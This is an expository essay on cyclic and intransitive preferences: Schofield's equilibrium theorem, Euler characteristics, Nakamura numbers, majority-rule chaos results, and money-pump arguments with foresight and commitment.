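Schofield extends the existence result to some curved menus, but not to the circle. For the agent with clockwise preferences, H(x) contains one direction at every point, so the local condition holds everywhere. A path that covers only a short stretch of the circle cannot return to its start without turning back, so there are no local cycles. But a full trip around the circle is a cycle, and there is no equilibrium.

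On the surface of a sphere, the same kind of preference does have an equilibrium. Suppose someone on a globe always wants to go east. They can go round the equator, or any other circle of latitude, forever. But at the north and south poles no direction is east, so both poles are equilibria. Changing the preference cannot remove every equilibrium unless it makes the field of preferred directions discontinuous or creates local cycles.

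The difference between a circle and a sphere comes from a number called the Euler characteristic. To calculate it for a surface, we can imagine a landscape on it, count the pits and peaks, and subtract the number of saddles. The answer is the same for every landscape on that surface, apart from degenerate ones with features such as flat plains. For example, raising a new hill on a slope adds a peak, but also a saddle between the hill and the higher ground behind it.

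In other dimensions, a level point counts as plus one if it has an even number of independent downward directions, and as minus one if it has an odd number. The highest point of a circle has one such direction, so it counts as minus one.

| Space | Level points in a simple landscape | Euler characteristic | Does the local condition guarantee an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | One lowest point, one highest point | 1 − 1 = 0 | No |
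| Surface of a ring doughnut | One pit, two saddles, one peak | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | No |
| Surface of a sphere | One pit, one peak | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| Disc, shaped like a bowl | One pit | 1 | Yes |

Schofield's theorem is that if a compact space of this kind has a non-zero Euler characteristic, and a continuous field on it satisfies the local condition everywhere, then some point has no improving direction. For a space without edges, such as a sphere, we can prove this by assuming that every point has an improving direction and deriving a contradiction:

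1. **Choose an arrow at every point.** As in Yannelis and Prabhakar's proof, we can average improving directions using weights that vary continuously from point to point. This gives each point x an arrow in Con H(x), and the arrows vary continuously. By the local condition, no arrow has length zero.
2. **Slide every point along its arrow.** If the distance is short enough, every point ends up somewhere other than where it started.
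3. **Apply Lefschetz's fixed-point theorem.** Solomon Lefschetz's theorem implies that if the Euler characteristic is not zero, any continuous sliding of the space into itself leaves at least one point where it started. This contradicts step 2.

For the sphere, this is the "hairy ball" theorem that nobody can comb the hair on a ball flat without leaving a tuft or a bald spot. The Euler characteristic of a sphere alternates between 0 and 2 as the number of dimensions increases. It is 0 for a circle, 2 for the surface of an ordinary ball, and 0 for the three-dimensional sphere that bounds a four-dimensional ball.

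The converse of the theorem does not hold for individual preferences. A preference on a circle can have an equilibrium, as when someone on a Ferris wheel wants to be as high as possible. But the local condition does not guarantee one, because a circle always allows preferences like the clockwise one. The surface of a doughnut allows a similar preference for going round the ring in one direction.

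### Reaching an equilibrium by small improvements

An agent who keeps making small improvements may never reach an equilibrium, even when one exists and there are no local cycles. In the triangle of lotteries over rock, paper and scissors, the local condition holds at every lottery, and only the maximal lottery has no improving direction. An agent who starts at any other lottery inside the triangle can keep improving forever by circling the maximal lottery. These cycles are not local, because a cycle through a given lottery has to go round the maximal one and so cannot be arbitrarily small.

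Deissenberg (1992), in *Limit cycles in local preference optimization*, finds the same problem for a consumer who does not know in advance which affordable bundle is best and searches by continuously moving in an improving direction. A consumer with intransitive preferences who does not always take the direction of fastest improvement may be drawn into a cycle and never reach the best bundle.

Hosoya studies consumers who know only how they value each good at their current bundle, and proves that they are certain to find a stopping point, whatever method of improvement they use, if and only if two conditions hold. They must have no Ville curves, and they must satisfy a version of the weak axiom, which requires that if moving directly away from y is an improvement at x, then moving towards x is an improvement at y. Together, the two conditions mean that the consumer behaves like a utility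 maximiser. An intransitive consumer can therefore have an equilibrium but no reliable way to reach it by small steps.

Prices can also cycle in markets made up entirely of utility maximisers. In an example that Herbert Scarf published in 1960, prices rise for goods in excess demand and fall for goods in excess supply, but they circle the equilibrium without getting any closer to it. Schofield notes that rock-paper-scissors produces the same motion when players adjust their strategies over time. A slight change to the market can turn the closed orbits into spirals towards or away from the equilibrium.

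## Majority rule, where transitive voters produce cycles

A group can violate the Fan condition and have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do, as with the three voters on the disc. Whether this can happen depends on how many people vote, how many votes a change needs, and how many dimensions the options have.

### Why coalitions breach the Fan condition

A single coalition satisfies the Fan condition whenever its members do. The options that all its members prefer to x lie in every member's preferred set, so if x were a weighted average of those options, each member would violate the condition.

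But a voting rule usually has many winning coalitions, and an option beats x if any one of them supports it. The group's preferred set is therefore a union of coalition sets:

P(x) = ⋃ ⋂ Pᵢ(x),

where the intersection is over the members i of a winning coalition and the union is over all winning coalitions. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, describes the coalition sets as petals. In Miller's example with five voters, four petals surround x, each from a different majority. No petal has x in its convex hull, but their union does.

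If every voter satisfies the Fan condition, two petals never point in exactly opposite directions under majority rule. Any two majorities share a voter, who would have to prefer options on both sides of x to x itself, and the Fan condition rules this out. On a line there are only two directions, so the majority satisfies the condition too.

This is the setting of Duncan Black's 1948 median voter theorem. Suppose an odd number of voters choose a tax rate. Each has an ideal rate and, of any two rates on the same side of it, prefers the closer. The median voter's ideal rate then beats every other rate. If someone proposes a higher rate, the median voter and everyone with a lower ideal rate form a majority against it. Miller shows that the majority preference is also transitive in this case. In a plane, three petals are enough to surround x.

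### The Nakamura number

The Nakamura number of a voting rule, after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. Here are three examples:

- **Three voters who need two votes: 3.** Any two winning coalitions share a voter, but the three pairs have no voter in common.
- **Four voters who need three votes: 4.** Each winning coalition leaves out at most one voter, so it takes four coalitions to leave out everyone.
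- **One hundred voters who need 67 votes: 4.** Each winning coalition leaves out at most 33 voters. Three coalitions leave out at most 99, so at least one voter belongs to all three, but four coalitions can leave out all 100.

If a change needs q of n votes, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up to a whole number (Freixas and Kurz 2017, *Bounds for the Nakamura number*). For simple majority rule with three or more voters, it is 3, except with four voters. If one voter has a veto, that voter belongs to every winning coalition, so the number is infinite by convention.

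For a finite set of options, the Nakamura number is the smallest number of options for which the core can be empty. If there are 100 voters and an option needs 67 votes to beat another, any three options include an unbeaten one, but four might not. Suppose 25 voters have each of the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 75 votes to 25.

Nakamura's theorem assumed that voters have acyclic preferences. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, show that each voter only needs to have an unbeaten option on the menu. Suppose that for every option on the menu, some winning coalition prefers another. If there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, these coalitions have a member in common. For every option, that voter prefers another, which contradicts the assumption that each voter has an unbeaten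 option.

### How many dimensions a voting rule can handle

For menus with infinitely many options, the number of dimensions matters instead. *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* (Schofield 1984) proves that local cycles cannot occur if the number of dimensions is at most the Nakamura number minus 2. If the voters also have convex preferences and the menu is compact and convex, the core is not empty.

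The result on the core follows from Fan's theorem. Let w be the number of dimensions and ν the Nakamura number, and suppose that w is at most ν − 2 but the group violates the Fan condition at x. By Carathéodory's theorem, x is then a weighted average of at most w + 1 options that beat it. For each of these options, a winning coalition prefers it to x. There are at most ν − 1 such coalitions, so they share a member, who prefers all of the options to x. That voter violates the Fan condition, which contradicts the assumption that every voter satisfies it.

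So the group satisfies the Fan condition if each voter does. If the voters' preferences also have open lower sections, so does the group's, and some option is unbeaten. This argument does not require the voters to be transitive. Applied to small moves, the same reasoning shows that no combination of improving moves cancels out, and the construction of local cycles needs a combination that does.

The theorem covers one dimension, the median voter's case, when the Nakamura number is 3, and two dimensions when it is 4. For example, four voters who need three votes always have an unbeaten point in the plane. If their ideal points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal, the unbeaten point is where the diagonals cross.

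Joseph Greenberg found the same limit in 1979, expressed as a share of the votes. In w dimensions, the core is never empty if a change needs more than w/(w + 1) of the votes. This threshold is half on a line, two thirds in a plane and three quarters in three dimensions. The two statements agree because, with n voters and q votes needed for a change, any w + 1 winning coalitions share a member exactly when (w + 1)(n − q) < n, which rearranges to q > wn/(w + 1).

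At or below Greenberg's quota, some electorates have an empty core. A majority of the three voters on the disc is exactly two thirds of the votes, so they are just outside the guarantee. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, point out that the quota approaches unanimity as the number of dimensions grows. They give the example of dividing a cake among n people, where any n − 1 of them can always agree to share out the other person's slice. The division has n − 1 dimensions, so Greenberg's quota requires all n votes.

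A much lower quota is enough if voters prefer policies closer to their ideal points and those points have a log-concave density, such as a bell curve. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that a 64% rule then guarantees an unbeaten policy in any number of dimensions. An electorate split into three distant camps does not meet the density condition.

### Plott's symmetry condition

Greenberg's theorem does not determine how often the core is empty below the quota. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that under simple majority rule the core is nonempty only by coincidence. In the simplest case, an odd number of voters have different ideal points in a plane, and each prefers policies closer to their own ideal point. A policy x is unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from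 x.

To see why, suppose first that x is nobody's ideal point. Draw a line through x that misses every ideal point. Since the number of voters is odd, a majority have their ideal points on one side of the line, and they all gain from a small move from x toward that side, at right angles to the line.

Now suppose x is one voter's ideal point, and a line runs through x and the ideal point of another voter, Dana. If nobody else is on the line, an odd number of voters remain, so one side has more than half of them. Tilting the line slightly around x puts Dana on that side too, which gives it a majority of all voters. Only a voter directly across x from Dana could prevent this.

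For example, with five voters at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the centre is unbeaten. But if the last voter moves to (0.1, −1), that voter and those at (1, 0) and (0, 1) all prefer (0.05, 0.0025) to the centre. No other policy is unbeaten either, so a small change in one voter's views has emptied the core.

### Where a sequence of votes can lead

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if voters prefer policies closer to their ideal points and the core is empty, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other and back again. His second theorem, in 1979, covered much more general preferences.

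The three voters can illustrate this if the menu is the whole plane instead of the disc. The first policy is the centre. Each new proposal lies just short of the current policy's reflection across one side of the triangle. The two voters at the ends of that side are equally far from the current policy and its reflection, so they are slightly closer to the proposal than to the current policy and vote for the proposal.

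| Vote | New policy (approximate) | Distance from the centre | Supporters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 1.0 | Ben and Cara |
| 2 | (1.73, 0) | 1.7 | Ann and Cara |
| 3 | (−1.73, 2) | 2.6 | Ann and Ben |
| 4 | (−1.73, −3) | 3.5 | Ben and Cara |
| 5 | (4.33, 0.5) | 4.4 | Ann and Cara |

After five votes, the policy is so far from the centre that all three voters would rather return there, and a sixth vote completes the cycle.

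Miller explains the general theorem using median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If r is its radius, a policy beats everything that is more than 2r further from the yolk's centre. But if the core is empty, every policy also loses to some policy further out. So for any chosen target, a sequence of votes can move outwards until it reaches a policy that the target beats. For the three voters, r is 0.5, so no single vote can move the policy more than 1 unit further from the centre.

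Schofield's 1978 theorem concerns continuous paths along which a majority gains at every moment. Miller complains that people often confuse it with McKelvey's. In a plane, such a path essentially cannot leave the Pareto set, which contains the policies from which no change can help one voter without hurting another. For the three voters, this set is the triangle. Just below the side between Ben and Cara, every small move that a majority supports leads back up towards the triangle. The votes in the table avoid this restriction by jumping across the triangle.

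### When an empty core is typical

Plott's condition shows that a core can exist by coincidence. It is more useful to know when a core can persist under small changes in voters' preferences. McKelvey and Schofield published bounds on the number of dimensions for which this is possible, but Jeffrey Banks showed in 1995 that their proofs contained a subtle error. Saari (1997) derived the correct bounds in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*.

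If changing a policy takes q of n votes, an unbeaten policy at a voter's ideal point can survive small changes in voters' preferences when the policy space has at most 2q − n dimensions. Under simple majority rule, 2q − n is 1 when n is odd and 2 when n is even. The core is therefore typically empty in two or more dimensions when n is odd, and in three or more when n is even.

An even electorate in a plane can have an unbeaten point without the pairing that odd electorates require. Suppose one voter is at the centre of a circle and five others are evenly spaced around it. A move away from the centre needs four votes, all from the outer five. Any four of those voters span an angle of 216°, so no direction is within 90° of all four ideal points, and nothing beats the centre. If everyone's ideal point moves slightly, there is still an unbeaten policy, at the middle voter's new ideal point. This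 example contradicts Miller's statement that with six or more voters, an unbeaten point requires essentially the same pairing as in odd electorates.

The table compares the dimensions in which the core is never empty with those in which it can at least survive small changes.

| Voters | Votes needed | Core never empty | Core can survive small changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 dimension | 1 dimension |
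| 4 | 3 | Up to 2 | Up to 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Up to 2 |
| 100 | 51 | 1 | Up to 2 |
| 101 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 67 | Up to 2 | Up to 34 |

Between the two limits, some electorates have a core that survives small changes, and others have no core. For instance, when a proposal needs 67 of 100 votes to win, both kinds exist in ten dimensions. Saari's bounds do not give the proportion of each.

Saari gives a separate bound for unbeaten policies that are not any voter's ideal point. This bound does not affect the table, but it can matter for rules that require more than three quarters of the votes. For example, if changing the policy requires 30 of 35 votes, an unbeaten policy at a voter's ideal point can survive small changes in preferences in up to 25 dimensions, and one that is not at an ideal point can survive them in up to 26.

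Saari interprets 2q − n as the number of voters who must switch sides to replace the current policy. If q voters chose it, the n − q who opposed it need that many more votes to reach q. The bound allows roughly one issue for each voter who must switch. Saari's example is the Catholic Church, which in 1179 began requiring a two-thirds majority to elect a pope, after simple majorities had led to rival popes. To replace a pope elected by two thirds, his opponents would have to persuade half of his supporters to switch.

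### The dispute about chaos

The name "chaos theorem" usually refers to McKelvey's and Schofield's results, though Schofield also uses it for Saari's. According to *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model* (Banks, Duggan and Le Breton, 2003), scholars such as William Riker (1980) concluded from this literature that political decisions are arbitrary outcomes of particular institutions, so no general theory of them is possible.

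McKelvey's theorem shows that a path of majority votes exists between any two policies, but not that a legislature will follow it. To lead the three voters through the votes in the table, someone would have to control the agenda, know everyone's preferences and rely on the voters to choose the policy they prefer in each vote. Ann might stop doing so after the first vote if she considers where the next proposal would lead.

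Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, studies voters who refuse to replace a with b if some option that beats b would be worse for them than a. In Condorcet's paradox, this makes all three options stable. Two voters prefer B to A, but C beats B, and one of the two likes C less than A, so that voter keeps A. Rubinstein proves that some option is always stable in this sense if the menu is finite and voters have strict rankings, or if the menu is compact and convex and standard assumptions hold. The weakness is that such caution can preserve an option that everyone would like to replace.

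Institutions can also prevent cycles, as Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979. Suppose the three voters must decide the two budget items separately. Their ideal changes to the first item are −0.87, 0 and 0.87, and the median is 0. For the second item they are −0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the median is −0.5. The policy (0, −0.5) therefore beats any proposal to change one item. It would lose to some proposals that change both, but the rules forbid them. The result depends on how the rules divide the budget into items.

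Miller's own reply needs no special rules and relies on the uncovered set, which contains the policies that no other policy covers. Policy x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats. A party then does at least as well by proposing x as by proposing y, whatever its rival proposes. Miller cites theoretical work showing that electoral competition, strategic voting and free coalition formation all lead to uncovered policies. An uncovered policy also beats any other either directly or through one intermediate policy, so it can be reached in at most two votes.

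The uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre, where r is again the yolk's radius. *In Search of the Uncovered Set* (Miller 2007) describes computer experiments in which it usually extends only a little more than 2r from the centre. The yolk tends to shrink as the electorate grows. When ideal points are drawn at random from a uniform or normal distribution, the yolk's radius with several hundred voters is about a quarter of its radius in most small committees. Banks and colleagues prove that if voters' ideal points are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the uncovered set converges to the centre of that distribution as the number of voters increases, even though the core is empty at every stage.

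So the uncovered set is small and central in large electorates without sharp divisions, but not in every electorate. For the three voters, it is the entire triangle. Miller also considers a legislature like the US House of Representatives, with 435 members in two tight clusters of 218 and 217. The yolk is much larger than it would be if the members were scattered, and it lies against the inner edge of the majority cluster instead of in the middle. If one member changed sides, the yolk would jump to the other cluster. William Bianco, Ivan Jeliazkov and Itai Sened had found in 2004 that the uncovered sets they computed for the House were larger than expected and skewed towards the majority party.

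Even then, the House would need only a slightly larger majority to have an unbeaten policy. Miller finds that, for both the scattered and the clustered members, the core is non-empty if a change needs 230 of the 435 votes, or about 53%. Greenberg's theorem requires 291 because it has to cover the worst possible arrangement.

Legislatures appear more stable than an empty core would suggest, a puzzle Gordon Tullock raised in his 1981 paper "Why so much stability?" This stability does not settle which reply to Riker is right, since procedural rules, cautious voters and a small uncovered set would all make outcomes look stable. A group could also avoid cycles by using expected majority margins to compare lotteries, as maximal lotteries do, but that is a different voting rule.

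### Voters who ignore small improvements

Crès and Tvede propose another answer to Tullock's question in a working paper from October 2025. They suggest that majority rule is stable partly because voters' own preferences are incomplete or intransitive.

They assume that all the options a voter prefers to x lie in a cone with its tip at x. The cone contains every direction within an angle α of some central direction, which can vary with x and from voter to voter. For voters who prefer policies closer to their ideal, α is 90°. A smaller α means that the voter supports changes in a narrower range of directions. A policy is a majority equilibrium if no more than half of all voters prefer any one alternative to it.

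In a plane, a majority equilibrium exists if α is less than 60° for every voter. If a policy x were an average of policies that beat it, it would be an average of two or three of them, and at least two of these would lie in directions from x that are 120° or more apart. But any two majorities share a voter, so some voter would prefer both of those policies to x. Both directions would then have to lie in that voter's cone, which is less than 120° wide, so this is impossible. The group therefore satisfies the Fan condition, and some policy is unbeaten.

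The limit is about 55° in three dimensions. It falls towards 45° as the number of dimensions grows, so any α below 45° is enough for any number of issues. Crès and Tvede conjecture that 60° might be enough in every case.

Suppose, for example, that Ann, Ben and Cara each support a change only if it brings policy more than 13.4% closer to their ideal point, which corresponds to an α of 60°. The centre of the disc is then a majority equilibrium, because the best that any pair can do for both members is to move policy to the midpoint between their ideal points. This reduces each member's distance from 1 to 0.866, an improvement of 13.4%, which is just too small to win their support. Crès and Tvede suggest that voters might behave this way because they are unsure exactly what each policy involves, or because considering alternatives takes effort.

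Larger electorates seem to need much less of this reluctance. Crès and Tvede simulated voters with ideal points placed randomly on a circle and calculated how small α must be for the centre to be a majority equilibrium. The average was 67° with 50 voters and 80° with 300. For voters who ignore small gains, these angles correspond to thresholds of about 8% and 1.5%.

The explanation has two weaknesses. First, the centre stays unbeaten because voters are reluctant to change, not because their preferences are intransitive. A voter with SSB preferences can have cycles, but their preferred sets fill a half-space near x, so α is 90° and the theorem does not apply. The voters who ignore gains of 13.4% or less have transitive strict preferences, and only their indifference is intransitive. Second, Crès and Tvede cite experiments in which people have intransitive or incomplete preferences, but they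 do not estimate α for real voters.

The other is that the definition of a majority equilibrium counts voters with no preference as votes for the status quo. Suppose the proposal is to move from the centre to (0, 0.2). This brings Ann 20% closer to her ideal point, so she votes in favour. Ben and Cara end up further from theirs, but not by enough to care. If they abstain and only the votes cast count, the proposal wins by one vote to none. Crès and Tvede prove that a majority equilibrium also survives this kind of vote under further assumptions. One is that voters prefer even a small step towards any option they do not consider worse than the status quo. Voters who ignore small improvements do not meet that assumption.

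## What this means for coherence arguments about agents

A coherence argument is meant to show that agents whose preferences break some rule will do badly by their own standards. According to one such argument, an agent with cyclic preferences has no option they can rationally choose. According to another, a trader can use the cycle as a money pump and charge the agent for something they already had. Fan's theorem answers the first argument in many cases. It is a much weaker reply to the second, because the trader never offers the agent the whole convex menu at once.

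### Whether a cycle leaves nothing to choose

The first argument has three premises:

1. An agent can rationally choose an option only if there is no available option that they strictly prefer to it.
2. Whatever an agent with cyclic preferences chooses, there is an available option that they strictly prefer.
3. Rational preferences always leave an agent something that they can rationally choose.

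If all three are true, cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) cites a 1964 argument of this kind by the economist Gordon Tullock.

Premise 2 is true when the menu contains only rock, paper and scissors. It is false for the thermostat, where 20 degrees is unbeaten, and for the agent with unequal rock-paper-scissors margins, who has a maximal lottery. A defender of the argument can use a weaker premise, that the agent has no unbeaten option on *some* possible menu. This is true of every cycle, since the cycle's own members form such a menu. But an agent with a die can add lotteries to any finite menu, and then whether any option is unbeaten depends on the agent's preferences over lotteries. An agent who hates leaving things to chance, or whose preferences satisfy independence, still has no unbeaten option.

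In his more ambitious version, Tullock asks which option the person would take if offered A, B and C together. He argues that if they take A, they must prefer it to both B and C, which contradicts their supposed preference for C over A. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, replies that preference compares two options at a time, so taking A from a menu of three does not show that the person prefers A to C.

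Baumann's example is Fred, who is deciding on lunch. Fred prefers spaghetti for $4 to a slice of pizza for $2, and veal for $6 to the spaghetti, because an extra $2 hardly matters to him. But an extra $4 does matter, so he prefers the pizza to the veal. Baumann scores each comparison by adding the advantage in taste to the advantage in price:

| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
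| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Veal over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over veal | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

These totals work like the margins in SSB preferences. If Fred also judges lotteries by their average margin, his maximal lottery gives the veal and the pizza a probability of about 3/8 each and the spaghetti about 1/4.

Baumann rejects premise 3 without relying on lotteries. Fred's situation leaves him with no best option, and nobody can blame him for failing to do something impossible. This reply also covers agents with no unbeaten lottery, but it doesn't help Fred choose a lunch.

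One can also reject premise 1. Gustafsson discusses a rule from the political theorist Thomas Schwartz that permits any option that is uncovered in Miller's sense. In a cycle of three, each option is uncovered, so the agent may choose any of them. The rule still excludes bad choices. For example, if the menu also contains a copy of rock that costs £1, ordinary rock covers the copy, so the agent may not choose it.

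### Reasoning to a decision inside a cycle

Vartiainen models deliberation as considering one option at a time and either taking it or replacing it with another. If the chooser never takes one, they get a bad outcome. A *cognitive equilibrium* is a plan for deliberating such that no finite number of departures from it gets the chooser something they prefer.

For rock-paper-scissors, Vartiainen's general construction gives a simple plan. If the chooser passes up an object the plan would have given them, they will afterwards settle only for that object or the one it beats. Suppose they are about to take rock and consider switching to paper. If they switched, they would then settle only for rock or scissors, so they would move on from paper to scissors, which they like less than rock. They therefore take rock.

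They would also carry out the threat. With scissors in front of them, they would like to go back to rock. But once they had passed up scissors, they would settle only for scissors or paper, so they would move on from rock to paper, which scissors beats.

Vartiainen proves that an equilibrium of this kind exists for every preference that ranks all pairs in a finite menu without ties, even if it contains cycles. The chooser has to remember how they got to the current option, because they take scissors after some histories and refuse it after others. If their decision can depend only on the option in front of them, an equilibrium exists only when some option is unbeaten.

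The result also depends on limiting the chooser to finitely many departures. Vartiainen defends this by arguing that someone who could revise the whole plan would need a further process for choosing plans, when the model is already supposed to include all of their reasoning. A more serious limitation here is that the deliberation must have no fixed last step, and the money pumps below all have one. At a last step, the chooser has no later punishment to fear and takes whichever option they prefer.

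### A pump with a fee of £1

Suppose the agent with unequal rock-paper-scissors margins values each point of margin at £2. They start with rock and £10, and a trader offers them three swaps for £1 each.

| Trade | Object given up | Object received | Value of the swap to the agent | Money left after the fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | Paper | £4 | £9 |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | £6 | £8 |
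| 3 | Scissors | Rock | £2 | £7 |

Every swap is worth more to the agent than the fee, but the agent ends up with rock again and £3 less, and the trader can then repeat the swaps.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of this kind in 1955. Gustafsson requires only that the agent gives up something they care about, which need not be money, and assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would accept some small loss to get it.

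As an argument against cyclic preferences, the pump needs two premises:

1. Some possible series of offers leads an agent with cyclic preferences to pay for what they could have kept for free, even if they are otherwise rational and know all the offers in advance.
2. If preferences lead an otherwise rational agent to do this, the preferences are irrational.

Knowledge of the offers matters because losing to a trader who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

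Fan's theorem does not help the agent here. Suppose the agent can respond to the first offer with any lottery between keeping rock and swapping it for paper. Ignoring the fee, the menu is convex and has an unbeaten option, which is to take paper for certain. At each later offer, the unbeaten option is again to swap for certain, so an agent who always chooses an unbeaten option goes all the way round the cycle.

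### What foresight changes

The pump in the table works only if the agent considers each trade on its own. Suppose they know that the offers end as soon as they refuse one, and they work backwards from the last:

- At the third offer, they would swap scissors for rock.
- At the second offer, accepting therefore means ending with rock and £7, while refusing means keeping paper and £9. They prefer the latter, so they would refuse.
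- At the first offer, accepting therefore means ending with paper and £9. They prefer this to rock and £10, so they accept.

The agent pays £1 for a swap they want and then stops. Frederic Schick made this point in 1986, and for some years many philosophers thought it refuted the money pump argument.

Włodek Rabinowicz answered it in *Money Pump with Foresight*, where the trader persists. In Gustafsson's version, the trader repeats an offer if the agent refuses it, makes at most three offers in total, and charges only for the swap back to the original object. An agent who reasons backwards from the last offer accepts all three. But this reasoning involves predicting what the agent would do after making an irrational choice, and it is not obvious that someone who has just acted irrationally should trust themselves to act rationally later.

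Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this weakness. In their pump, the agent again starts with rock, and accepting any offer ends the series:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | They pay £1 and keep rock | They get offer 2 |
| 2 | They swap rock for scissors | They get offer 3 |
| 3 | They swap rock for paper | They keep rock for free |

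The agent would take paper at the third offer. At the second, they are therefore choosing between scissors and paper, and would take scissors. So at the first offer they are choosing between scissors and rock with £1 less. Rock is worth £2 more to them than scissors, so they pay the £1, even though they could have kept rock for free by refusing all three offers.

At each step, backward reasoning recommends the choice that ends the series. The argument therefore assumes only that the agent is rational, and expects to be rational, at points they can reach without making a mistake. Gustafsson adds that a longer series can make the agent pay more than $1 million, provided that their preferences would not change if they were given the same small sum whichever option they chose.

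One objection is that paying the £1 is rational, since the agent knows that they would not keep rock if they refused. Gustafsson agrees, but blames the agent's preferences. The agent cannot rely on keeping rock because they prefer paper to rock and scissors to paper.

Arif Ahmed proposes that the agent should refuse any option that could lead to a result they would never choose from the full list of results. Nobody would choose rock with £1 less when plain rock is on the list, so under this rule the agent refuses the first offer and avoids paying for what they could have had for free. But if they continue to choose what they prefer, they end up with scissors, which they like less than rock with the £1 fee paid.

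### What commitment changes

The agent would keep both rock and the £1 if they could plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when they hold rock and would rather have paper. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how an agent might stick to a plan and rejects all of them as defences of cyclic preferences. The main possibilities are these:

- **Acting against the preference.** The agent refuses paper although they prefer it. Gustafsson regards this as irrational, because their preferences already take account of everything they care about.
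- **Changing the preference.** Adopting the plan makes them prefer rock to paper. This stops the pump, but it concedes that the original preferences were the problem.
- **Removing the choice.** They make themselves unable to accept paper. This is an extra option that the original series of offers did not contain, and it may cost more than £1.
- **Caring about the plan.** They prefer keeping rock and sticking to the plan over taking paper and abandoning it. Gustafsson replies that having once made a plan is no reason to follow it when the reasons for making it have gone.

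The last reply is the most disputable, because it relies on a restriction on what agents can rationally care about, and many people do care about keeping their resolutions. Without some restriction, though, an agent could excuse any pattern of choices by describing the outcomes in enough detail. For instance, it could treat "rock, when I could have had it for free" as a different outcome from rock.

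These objections concern whether cyclic preferences are rational, not whether anyone will lose money because of them. An agent who can bind themselves for 50p will do so and save the other 50p of the fee. Gustafsson's argument requires only a possible situation in which they cannot bind themselves.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on the forum LessWrong, objects that pump arguments treat agents as if they had no memory. Memory alone does not stop the three-offer pump, because an agent who remembers everything still prefers paper when the third offer comes. Letting the past affect the choice would help, but Gustafsson assumes that only the outcomes still within reach should matter.

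### After the lottery is drawn

Now suppose the agent starts with their maximal lottery. It ties with every other lottery, so they refuse to pay £1 for any swap. As long as nobody draws the lottery, no trader can pump them.

But the point of having the lottery is to get one of the objects. After the draw, the agent holds rock, paper or scissors and prefers one of the other two. The trader can then make the three offers from the previous pump, starting from the object the agent has drawn. Whatever the draw, the agent pays £1 and ends up with the same object, so their chance of getting each object hasn't changed.

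A single swap is enough to show the problem. Suppose that after the draw, the agent can pay £1 to exchange their object for the one they prefer to it.

| Object drawn | Probability | Object after the swap | Value of the swap minus the fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 1/2 | Paper | £3 |
| Paper | 1/6 | Scissors | £5 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | Rock | £1 |

Whatever they draw, they will want to swap. But before the draw, they judge a plan by the probability it gives them of ending up with each object. Swapping would give them paper with probability 1/2, scissors with probability 1/6 and rock with probability 1/3. They are indifferent between this lottery and the maximal one, so the fee makes swapping exactly £1 worse than keeping the drawn object. Before the draw, they would therefore pay up to £1 to stop themselves from swapping.

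The two judgements conflict because SSB preferences treat the lotteries as independent, but the swap always replaces an object with the one that beats it. Fred has the same problem if he rolls a die to choose his lunch. If it lands on pizza, he will prefer spaghetti.

The economist Mark Machina has an example in which it seems reasonable to stick with the result of a random draw. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. When Abigail wins the toss, the mother gives her the treat and does not want to toss again. According to Gustafsson, this is because the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly.

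An agent who cared about respecting the draw in this way could keep rock after drawing it. But "rock from a fair draw" would then be a different option from rock, and the agent would not have a cycle among the objects they can draw. An agent who cares only about which object they end up with has no such reason to keep what they draw. They can still choose the maximal lottery, so the argument that they have nothing to choose fails, but the lottery protects them from the money pump only if they can also commit to keeping the result.

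### Whether exploitation shows irrationality

Baumann rejects both the money pump and the no-choice argument. One reply to the money pump is that a rational person would see what the trader was doing and refuse to deal. This works against the simple pump, but not against the version with three offers that ends when the agent accepts one, because refusing the first offer leads to something the agent likes less.

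Another reply is that many philosophers accept intransitive indifference, as in Border's example of sugar in coffee, although a trader can exploit it too. The trader could keep swapping the coffee for a very slightly sweeter cup, then charge to return the first one. But the coffee drinker, being indifferent, could refuse the swaps without going against any preference, which an agent with a cycle of strict preferences cannot do. If the trader adds a penny to each cup to make the swaps attractive, the coffee drinker may have a strict cycle as well, and the two cases are then the same.

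Baumann's main reply is that the argument assumes a person can and should avoid intransitive preferences. If Fred has good reasons for each of his preferences, being open to exploitation is bad luck, or at worst a kind of irrationality for which nobody could blame him. This applies only to some cycles. Baumann thinks a person who ranks a banana above an apple, an apple above a peach, and a peach above a banana on taste alone is irrational, but Fred weighs two criteria, and small differences in price count for disproportionately little.

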